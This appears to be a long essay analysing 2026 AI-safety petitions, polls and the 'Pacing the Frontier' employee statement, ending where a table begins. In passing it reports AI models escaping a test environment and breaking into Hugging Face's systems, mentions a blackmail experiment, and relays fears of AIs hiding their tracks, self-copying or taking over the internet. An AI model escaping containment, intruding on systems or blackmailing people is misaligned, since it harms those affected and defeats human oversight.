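| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | No using AI as a shield against liability; liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; no undue influence over the rules; traceable causes of harm; professional duties for AI in fields such as law and medicine | "hold powerful AI companies accountable" |

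Someone who read only the summary has endorsed a general aim that very few people would reject. She has not knowingly endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence or prison sentences for executives, and nothing in the summary would lead her to expect either. "Accountable" covers prison sentences, but it also covers a fine or a committee hearing. A philosopher who thinks future AI systems might deserve legal rights could happily sign the summary but would have to refuse the Declaration.

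In its summary, Ekō also asks governments and companies to protect work, whereas the Declaration's principles require only that decisions about AI's role in transforming work have democratic support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American federation of trade unions, evidently noticed this gap. It endorsed the Declaration but asked in a supplementary statement for stronger labour rights, retraining and a voice for workers in how companies develop AI.

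Ekō can reply that its button reads "Sign The Declaration" and its main page links to the full text. By the strict standard Whittington applied to academics, a person who presses that button takes responsibility for all 33 principles. This seems too harsh on a member of the public who saw "Sign if you agree" directly above a short text and agreed with it. The fairer reading is that she endorsed the summary and trusted the organisers with the rest. If campaigners later tell a minister that a million people signed the Declaration, it will be true that a million people pressed the button, but the minister should not conclude that a million people want to prohibit superintelligence.

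In the PDF of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles", which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing with each of them. It would suit Moshe Vardi, who signed the pause letter reluctantly and has also endorsed the Declaration. The line is missing from the web page, where it would have helped.

The PDF also credits the preamble to the institute. Without that credit, a reader of the web page would naturally think all the endorsers were claiming that "an influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity.

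Organisations could state their reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, for instance, wrote beside its name that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Ekō's form has no box for reservations, so the people who signed through it, who had the least background, also had the fewest ways to qualify what they signed.

### How carefully people read what they agree to

The interviews with early signatories of the pause letter are little help in understanding people who sign through a web form, but research on online contracts gives some idea of what to expect. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students join a fictitious social network, and 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy altogether. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken about a quarter of an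 hour to read, and 93 per cent accepted them. The researchers had planted clauses in the terms, including one that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent of the students missed them.

People behave much the same way outside experiments. Yannis Bakos and two colleagues tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement (*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2014).

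People have more reason to read a petition than a software licence, because the text is the whole point of signing a petition, while someone installing software only wants the software. But they also risk even less by skipping the details, because a petition binds nobody. Based on the contract studies, one could guess that few of Ekō's signatories open the linked Declaration, and that nearly everyone who signs Team Human's statement has read it, because its two sentences appear directly above the form. Ekō could test the guess about its own petition by comparing clicks on the link with signatures.

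### What opinion polls add

Polls are a better guide than petitions to how many people hold a view, because pollsters try to reach a cross-section of the public and count those who disagree. But the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |
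| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Same poll | Prefer AI with humans in charge to fast AI with light rules | 80% to 10% |
| September 2026 poll of US voters | Support a bill for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Slow AI development or stop it | Slow it, but do not stop it |
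| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64%, 27% and 8% |

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports February figures from 1,004 likely voters, who chose between two packages. Eighty per cent chose the one that combined human control with privacy rights, protection for children and accountable companies, and 10 per cent chose the one that combined fast AI development with avoiding heavy rules and letting markets decide what worked. The institute describes this result as "a clear public mandate", but a voter who likes the current pace and also wants strong privacy rights would probably have picked the first package. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked only about speed, 35 per cent thought AI was developing at about the right speed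 or too slowly, far more than the 10 per cent who chose the institute's fast option.

The institute's own poll contains a smaller example. When voters could choose between human control and giving AI more independence for the sake of speed, 77 per cent chose control. When the institute asked only whether they agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI, 85 per cent did. The two questions differ slightly in content, but people answering surveys also tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative.

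CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans don't want to stop AI, while Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published the same month, reports that two-thirds of voters want to pause it. These results could both be accurate, because people who want AI to slow down may well think of a pause as a way of doing that. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 15 want to stop AI development for good, 50 want it to go more slowly and 35 are content. A pollster who asks about stopping would find 15 in favour, while one who asks about a pause could find as many as 65. A campaigner could cite whichever result she preferred.

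The bill also combined a ban on superintelligence with a pause, so a voter who wanted only the ban had to give a single answer on both. The 2025 figure of 64 per cent has a similar problem because it combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never allow it.

Each principle can have high support without most people being willing to sign the whole Declaration. In the institute's poll, 85 per cent agreed that humans should be able to override AI and 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence. At least 54 per cent must therefore have agreed with both, since 85 and 69 add up to 54 more than 100. Adding a third principle, that AI must not shield companies from liability (71 per cent), lowers the guaranteed minimum to 25 per cent. Adding a fourth, that AI should not supplant family and friendship (72 per cent), lowers it to zero. The real overlap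 is surely much larger, because people who like one principle tend to like the others. But it can't exceed 69 per cent, the support for the prohibition, and the other 29 principles could reduce it further.

The February figures do not show that the Declaration persuaded anybody, because the institute polled voters on 19 and 20 February, about two weeks before it published the text. To measure persuasion, a pollster would have to show the Declaration to a random half of the sample, ask everyone the same questions and compare the halves. Hiding the endorsers' names from some readers would help to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of endorsements by Bengio and Bannon.

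People can worry about the speed of AI development without worrying about losing control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A specialist who takes the 64 per cent figure as agreement with the 2023 statement on extinction is reading too much into it.

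### What a million signatures would be evidence of

Ekō writes that a million signatures would give it "a powerful public mandate". There is a decent democratic argument for taking such a number seriously. Polls give equal weight to someone who has thought about AI for years and someone who first considered it when the pollster asked, whereas a person who signs has at least acted. Petitions are also one of the few ways for people without money or connections to raise a subject with legislators, who may otherwise hear mostly from companies.

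The sceptical view is that the total number of signatures mainly measures how many people the campaign reached. According to figures from the campaign group ControlAI in The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single video the group paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. If one viewer in a hundred had signed a petition after watching, the group's own videos would have produced about 80 signatures and the paid video 16,000, although the message was equally persuasive to both audiences.

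A video's title also affects how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that drew few views. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Campaigns also have money to spend on publicity. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five American states, and it has funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety.

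Team Human's page advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. Those subscribers have not signed anything, though a hurried reader could take the number for the size of the movement. Someone who follows three of the channels is presumably counted three times, and one creator, Mark Rober, accounts for over a quarter of the total.

Unlike an election, a petition doesn't count the other side. If 100 million people see a petition and one million sign, the total doesn't show whether the other 99 million were opposed, indifferent or busy. Defenders of petitions can fairly say that promoting one widely isn't cheating, since political parties also buy advertisements and nobody discounts a vote because a leaflet prompted it. Wide promotion also gives the campaign many email addresses, which it can use to contact its supporters again.

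How much a legislator can learn from a petition depends on its text as well as the number of signatures. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* had gathered 29,455 signatures, a small fraction of Ekō's target. But Care2 addressed it to named senators and asked only for binding federal legislation on AI safety, so the senators know what the signers want. A senator who received a million signatures on Ekō's summary could vote for or against almost any AI bill and claim to be protecting human dignity.

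The postcodes that Team Human collects may prove more useful than its subscriber figures, because they could show a member of the House of Representatives how many signatures came from her district. A million American signatures, spread evenly, would be about 2,300 in each of the 435 districts. Ekō could not provide district counts because it asks signers only for their country.

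## The 2026 statement by employees of AI companies on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that ends with a request to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures by that evening. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Reporters connected the two events. The statement does not mention the break-in, but at least one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, called the break-in an "undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the page.

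### What the signatories requested

The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

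The signatories of the 2026 statement asked for tools to be built but left open whether anyone should use them. They did not ask any company to change what it was doing in July 2026, whereas the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted laboratories to stop training larger models immediately. The 2026 signatories also did not say who would decide to use the tools, on what evidence or for how long.

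The statement also did not name any tools for pacing. Tim Fist, cited in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed this out and suggested starting with transparency, a government able to monitor developers, and better enforcement of export controls on chips. Other proposals soon followed, several of which Mowshowitz collected in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Samuel Hammond wanted an industry consortium, exempt from some antitrust rules, that could enforce coordinated delays. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed options such as requiring companies to argue in detail that a system is safe or to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. A signatory could oppose all of these proposals and still want the government to look for better ones.

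The statement's scope is also a little unclear. The signatories first write about pacing "frontier-wide progress", but their request concerns "automated AI development". If a company trained a much larger model and human researchers did all the important work, tools for pacing frontier-wide progress would cover it, but tools for pacing automated development might not. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing whether automated research was "the right or only thing" for the government to pace. The distinction matters less as AI does more of the research at every leading company.

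### Soares's objections and Mowshowitz's replies

Nate Soares, who had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, reviewed the employees' statement clause by clause, and Mowshowitz published much of Soares's criticism with replies. Soares was glad the statement existed and thought it decent by 2024 standards, but he accused the drafters of "softpedaling".

Soares objected first to the opening, in which the signatories say that AI could create a dramatically better future "but that outcome is not guaranteed". He thought this a strange way to describe a dispute over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it, and it would look bad if their joint statement began by saying the bridge could create dramatically better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that this was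 the weakest sentence. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had criticised his company over its promise to pause, more or less agreed too. He signed happily, but put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40 per cent. Both he and someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could accept the sentence as true, which is presumably why the drafters chose it.

Soares also disliked the words "To realize AI's potential", which introduce the sentence about buying time. He complained that they make the benefits of AI the reason for slowing down, when AI also has the potential to wipe everyone out. Mowshowitz found this complaint too harsh but would have preferred "potential upside". Soares seems right, since Thomas gave avoiding catastrophe as the more pressing reason and the sentence would read well without the phrase.

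Soares next objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that outsiders would take this to mean current models that break out of test environments and hack companies. Signatories would mean future AIs that hide their tracks, copy themselves, make themselves more intelligent and eventually crush humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that the drafters were right to make it so.

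The signatories' comments offer a way to check this. Seventy had commented by the first evening, and akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy that a user of the software site GitHub saved that night, includes their comments and the list of names. Some signatories did mean what Soares expected. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. But Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed risks to safety, labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. An anonymous Meta employee worried about attacks on hospitals and schools, and thought people had exaggerated the security skills of the most advanced models.

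Soares was right that the phrase has two meanings but wrong about who holds each one. Signatories disagreed among themselves about what the phrase meant, much as outsiders would.

Mowshowitz's defence works well for the request the signatories made. Someone who fears attacks on hospitals and someone who fears extinction both have reason to want the option of more time. The full statement is also more definite about the danger just before the vague phrase, where the signatories warn that people may lose the ability to understand or control AI. The ambiguity will cause more trouble when somebody has to design the tools. Holding back a release for two months might give hospitals time to repair their software, but it would do little for someone who wants governments to be able to stop automated research everywhere for several years.

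Soares thought the references to "security measures" and "oversight" gave false comfort, since neither would restrain a machine that kept improving itself. Mowshowitz answered that both are necessary, even if not sufficient, and that people can agree on them first. Zachary Kenton, a signatory who leads a team at Google working on AI oversight, meant the reference to oversight literally. He wrote that oversight is "a tractable problem" but that researchers need more time.

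Soares proposed saying that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may need" already avoided committing signatories. Mowshowitz also preferred this wording but thought "stop" would have lost many signatures. He was probably right. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who was proud to have signed, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

The last disagreement about tone was over the phrase "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares read it as an attempt to pretend that the companies had things under control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one. Mowshowitz's reading fits the circumstances better, because the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively allowing releases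 of advanced models.

### What counts as pacing

Soares called "pace" a weasel word, while Mowshowitz thought it one of the drafters' best choices because it differs from "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compared pacing to keeping the brakes in working order and not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

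Dean Ball argued in 2025 that a prohibition on superintelligence could not become good policy. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, and he signed the new statement. He said he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

Suppose AI capabilities now improve by 10 units a year, automated research would raise this to 100, and governments agree to hold it at 30. Progress would then be three times as fast as today, but 70 per cent slower than without the agreement. A journalist who writes that the signatories want to slow AI down is comparing 30 with 100, while Ball, when he says AI would go faster than it does now, is comparing 30 with 10.

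"Pace" therefore suits Ball's position better than "pause" or "stop". But it also suits Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Holding progress at 30 may need different tools from bringing it to zero, and the government cannot tell from this word which tools the signatories want. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. By September, Amodei was using the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to argue for slowing down at once.

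### From wanting an option to wanting a slowdown

Many of the commenters wanted only the option of pacing AI development. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. She wanted to prepare because she thought nobody could safely invent a system for it during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a carefully planned attempt would be better than a sudden one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who distrusts governments with powerful technology, gave "a conflicted endorsement".

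Others attached conditions. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI, and hoped that starting early would produce a better one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic had an unusual view of slowing down, which for her meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety rather than doing less research and development.

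At the other end, David Clyde of OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". His colleague Leo Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", a claim Sawyer would dispute.

Only about 6 per cent of the first day's signatories left a comment, and people with strong or unusual views were probably the most likely to do so. The comments show the range of views but not how many signatories held each one. They also cast doubt on two simple summaries. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", which fits Hadfield better than Clyde. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the companies' employees were "terrified", which fits Clyde, but Nate Kratzer of Meta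 thought good outcomes were the most likely and signed because the risk of bad ones was too high to ignore.

Two signatories hoped the statement would create common knowledge, but of different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help to establish "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner of Google looked forward to the day when everyone in China, in the United States and at the companies could see that all the others "also think we need to slow this down". The signatures can create the common knowledge Schulman wanted, because every signatory endorsed the text, but not the kind Klingner wanted, because an engineer who counts the names still doesn't know how many signatories agree with Hadfield.

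Still, readers had far more information than readers of the 2023 pause letter, which listed signatories' names and affiliations but not their reasons for signing.

### Headlines about the request

The first headlines differed mainly over whether the signatories wanted a slowdown or the means to have one. BYOViral's *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026) lists eight of these headlines. NBC News was among the closest to the statement's text, reporting that top scientists had asked for "tools to pace AI development". Bloomberg left out the tools, so its readers would have thought the US government was to do the pacing itself. Reuters mentioned the global effort but described its purpose as managing risks, which is accurate but much less informative.

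*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, overstates the request in its first sentence, which says that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". Its second sentence gives the request correctly. A headline on the page of Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) says that insiders had asked for "a way to slow AI down", which is fair because it includes the words "a way".

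Accuracy also varied within one outlet. On 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described a request for tools to slow development if AI began advancing beyond human control. Three days later, the Axios headline *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026) left out that condition.

Some reports changed the subject of the request. The word "regulation" in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) fits Surraco's call for binding rules, but governance tools could also include a treaty or a monitoring agency. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reported a request to help slow down the "release" of the most advanced models. A company could slow its releases and keep automating its research in private, which is the danger the signatories described. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI made this point in his comment,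 where he warned that the wrong rules "may slow access without slowing the frontier".

Specialist readers mostly noticed how limited the statement's request was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the employees wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

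Politicians then used the statement to support their own demands. Rep. Lieu's office quoted it accurately in an article arguing for mandatory standards for developing advanced models, which the signatories had not requested. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that their top scientists had called for "a pause button". The phrase is a fair popular description of one tool the signatories might want, but Sanders went further and told the three executives to pause. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, without mentioning that the company had removed it in February.

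### How the names appear

According to the page, the comments "are made in a personal capacity" and don't necessarily represent any company's views. That is harder to accept from Dario Amodei, who is listed as "CEO, Anthropic" and decides what Anthropic's views are, than from an engineer. The request doesn't commit him to anything, since it asks the government to act, but a reader could fairly expect his company to help if the government does. Schulman wanted more, and wrote that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms themselves.

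The list gets much of its authority from the signatories' job titles, but the titles don't always show how senior someone is. Nicholas Joseph is listed as "Member of Technical Staff", a title he shares with hundreds of others, and only his comment shows that he leads the first and largest stage of training for Anthropic's models. Many people gave no title. The signatories also include recruiters, account executives and a content producer, so "AI workers" describes the whole group better than "scientists".

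The order of the names reflects prominence more than the date of signing. Schulman comes first, followed by senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Amodei was seventh on the first day. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 19 September lists Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence fifth and sixth, although neither was among the top names on the first day.

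It also makes support look more evenly spread across companies than it was. Meta had three of the first 20 names (15 per cent) but only 62 of the 1,134 signatories on 28 July (5 per cent). Names from the big companies alternate for some way down the list, but nearly all of the last few hundred named signatories work at Anthropic (533 signatures in total) or OpenAI (330).

One signatory appears as "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with an online following. Readers who know the pseudonym would recognise it sooner than his real name. Mowshowitz quotes him saying he had signed with his real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

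On the first day, 267 signatories, or 24 per cent, were anonymous. The list gives their employers but not their jobs. An anonymous signature adds to the total and helps colleagues judge how many others agree, but outsiders can't tell whether it belongs to a chief scientist or a new recruit, or ask the signatory to defend the text. About half the signatories of the February letter supporting Anthropic had withheld their names, so the July signatories seem to have felt safer or cared more about being visible.

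OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement on the day it appeared, though companies did not sign it. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI at some point, and that it would "hope to contribute" to work led by the US government. Anthropic said, "We support this petition". Neither company promised to slow down or to do anything by a particular date. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

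These endorsements made it less clear who had made the request. GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development* attributes it to the companies in the headline and mentions the employees only in the text below. The headline had some basis. Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He did not sign it himself. OpenAI's involvement is unexpected, because most people who hear of a letter from employees will imagine staff writing to their managers, or at least without them.

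### What share of the staff signed

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated what share of each company's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, using employee counts from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Share who signed | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signatures, 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
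| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if their entry repeats the name, as in "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". His figures are slightly higher than akrolsmir's from the same day, perhaps because of double counting or because more people had signed between the two counts. The difference barely changes the shares, which would be 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 per cent with akrolsmir's counts.

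The staff numbers are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts people who say they work at a company, so it can include contractors and former employees, and it misses employees without a profile. In February Axios put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000, while Trask's figure for July is 10,473. The company may have grown, or LinkedIn may overstate its size. If LinkedIn overstated it by a quarter, OpenAI's share would rise to 4.2 per cent, still less than half of Anthropic's, so the gap between the two companies is probably real.

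Google's share is much less certain, because Trask seems to have divided signatories from all of Google by the staff of its AI laboratory, DeepMind. At least one signatory works outside DeepMind, as a security officer in Google's cloud business. Of the nearly 200,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, the 199 signatories make up 0.1 per cent, about a twentieth of Trask's figure. The best number lies between the two, and finding it would require knowing how many of the 199 work at DeepMind.

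As with the February letter, a low share doesn't mean everyone else disagreed. Mowshowitz noted that the share was much higher among the best-known people. That seems right from the list, and it suggests the organisers concentrated on them.

The number of signatories grew slowly after the first day. It was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote on 29 July, 1,324 on 2 August and 1,386 on 19 September. More than four-fifths of the people on the September list had signed by the first evening.

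### The companies' letter on open weights

Companies had signed a different letter to the same government a few days before. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft organised and dated 24 July. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. They defended open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, against possible safety restrictions. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves a few providers in control of critical technology.

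A company that signs a letter takes an official position and counts as one signatory, whatever its size, while an employee who signs commits nobody else. At least one Microsoft employee and one Amazon employee signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, but their signatures don't indicate either company's policy. The line about personal capacity was most useful at Meta, whose chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg published an argument for spreading "personal superintelligence" as widely as possible.

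OpenAI signed the open-weights letter late and then endorsed the employees' statement. As recently as 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position instead.

A company can agree with both letters if it wants people to have open models today and governments to be able to slow the most dangerous research later. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so anyone who designs tools for pacing the frontier will have to decide what to do about open models that reach it. OpenAI said it hoped to work on this with "the open-source community" but left the decision for later.

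The two groups also had different interests at stake. Many of the companies were asking the government not to restrict products they make or use, whereas the employees were asking it to gain some power over the firms that pay them. People tend to believe a warning more readily when it goes against the speaker's interest. This adds less to the employees' credibility than it might, since two of the employers had welcomed the request, and a scheme that slowed everyone could help the current leaders stay ahead.

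### Whether signing cost anything

Signing carried little risk for most people at Anthropic. The company had called in June for a way to coordinate a slowdown, and Philstar (2026) quotes its co-founder Jack Clark saying that the industry had a gas pedal but "doesn't have a brake pedal". An employee who signed in July was agreeing with published company policy and with the chief executive. OpenAI's staff faced only slightly more risk once their employer had endorsed the text.

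However, the endorsements came after the statement went live, according to Notebookcheck, and many of the first 1,134 people must have signed before then. Someone at OpenAI who signed early, without knowing what management would say, took more of a risk than a colleague who signed in August, but the list doesn't show when each person signed.

The anonymous signatures only partly fit this account. In akrolsmir's copy, roughly a third of Google's signatories are anonymous, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of OpenAI's, as one would expect if people at Google were less sure of their employer's support. But Meta had not endorsed the statement either, and only about a sixth of its signatories were anonymous. More than a hundred people at Anthropic stayed anonymous even though their chief executive had signed. They may have worried more about future employers or strangers online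 than about dismissal.

Junior employees at Anthropic could even have felt pressure to sign, since they might want to be seen agreeing with the founders. That pressure can't have been very strong, because about nine in ten employees there did not sign. The slow growth in signatures after the first day also suggests that fear of an employer did not keep most people from signing, since the endorsements had removed much of that fear at two of the largest companies.

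If a company had endorsed the text, an employee's signature is therefore good evidence that they agreed with it, but not of how strongly they felt. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that employee letters work when they pressure management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and expected this one to achieve little because it was aimed at the government. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

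Writing some of the comments was harder than signing the statement. Swante Scholz of Google, which had not endorsed the statement, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

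## What "pacing" came to mean after executives adopted the word

In July, employees of AI companies had asked the US government for tools to slow AI down, in case the world ever needed them. Five weeks later, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to start pacing at once. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier laboratory to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The laboratories would negotiate the framework among themselves, and outsiders would be able to verify compliance. The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

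The legislators thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. They did not specify a rate, and it is hard to see how anyone would demonstrate that safety had moved ahead. If a laboratory's new model deceives people half as often as the old one but can work alone for twice as long, there is no common unit for deciding whether safety or capability improved more.

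### What Amodei committed Anthropic to in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace at which we improve" AI models. Amodei heads Anthropic, so this could be a promise about his own company or a request to the whole industry.

Amodei's three-step plan was mostly a request to other companies and to governments. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted those countries' governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic can't bring about either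 agreement alone.

He argued for slowing down without promising that Anthropic would do so. He was open about this, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It meant taking adequate time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm that they were. But a company that believes it has always taken adequate time can say it is pacing without changing anything.

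He made several claims to support the requests. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had done little damage, he said, but within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers can measure whether progress has sped up, but the forecast about the swarm is much harder to check, because a swarm might be able to take over the internet and never try.

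The evaluators were supposed to make later promises checkable. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". How much the evaluators add will depend on what they can see. Amodei promised "employee-like" access in the essay, but wrote of "permanent, employee-level access" in the post announcing it, which is reproduced in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither phrase is exact, because employees such as a recruiter and the head of a training team can open very different files.

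### "We will do the same"

Sam Altman replied the same day. The blogger Manton Reece, in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Altman called the commitment to independent evaluators "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same."

He had asserted that pacing was necessary and promised to let evaluators in. The headline of Constantin (2026) is "Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down and says OpenAI will do ...", from which most readers would conclude that OpenAI was going to slow down. The article's summary describes the promise correctly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was "right", but this doesn't commit xAI to anything.

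On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased because he thought the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he concluded that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's reply, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from the promise. Altman had set no date, and OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it is too early to conclude that he broke his promise. He promised to do "the same" as Anthropic, so the access Anthropic's evaluators have is a standard for judging whether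 he keeps it.

### What Anthropic did in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, went further. It proposed a law and also described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) report most of the terms.

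| Step | Terms | How an outsider could check |
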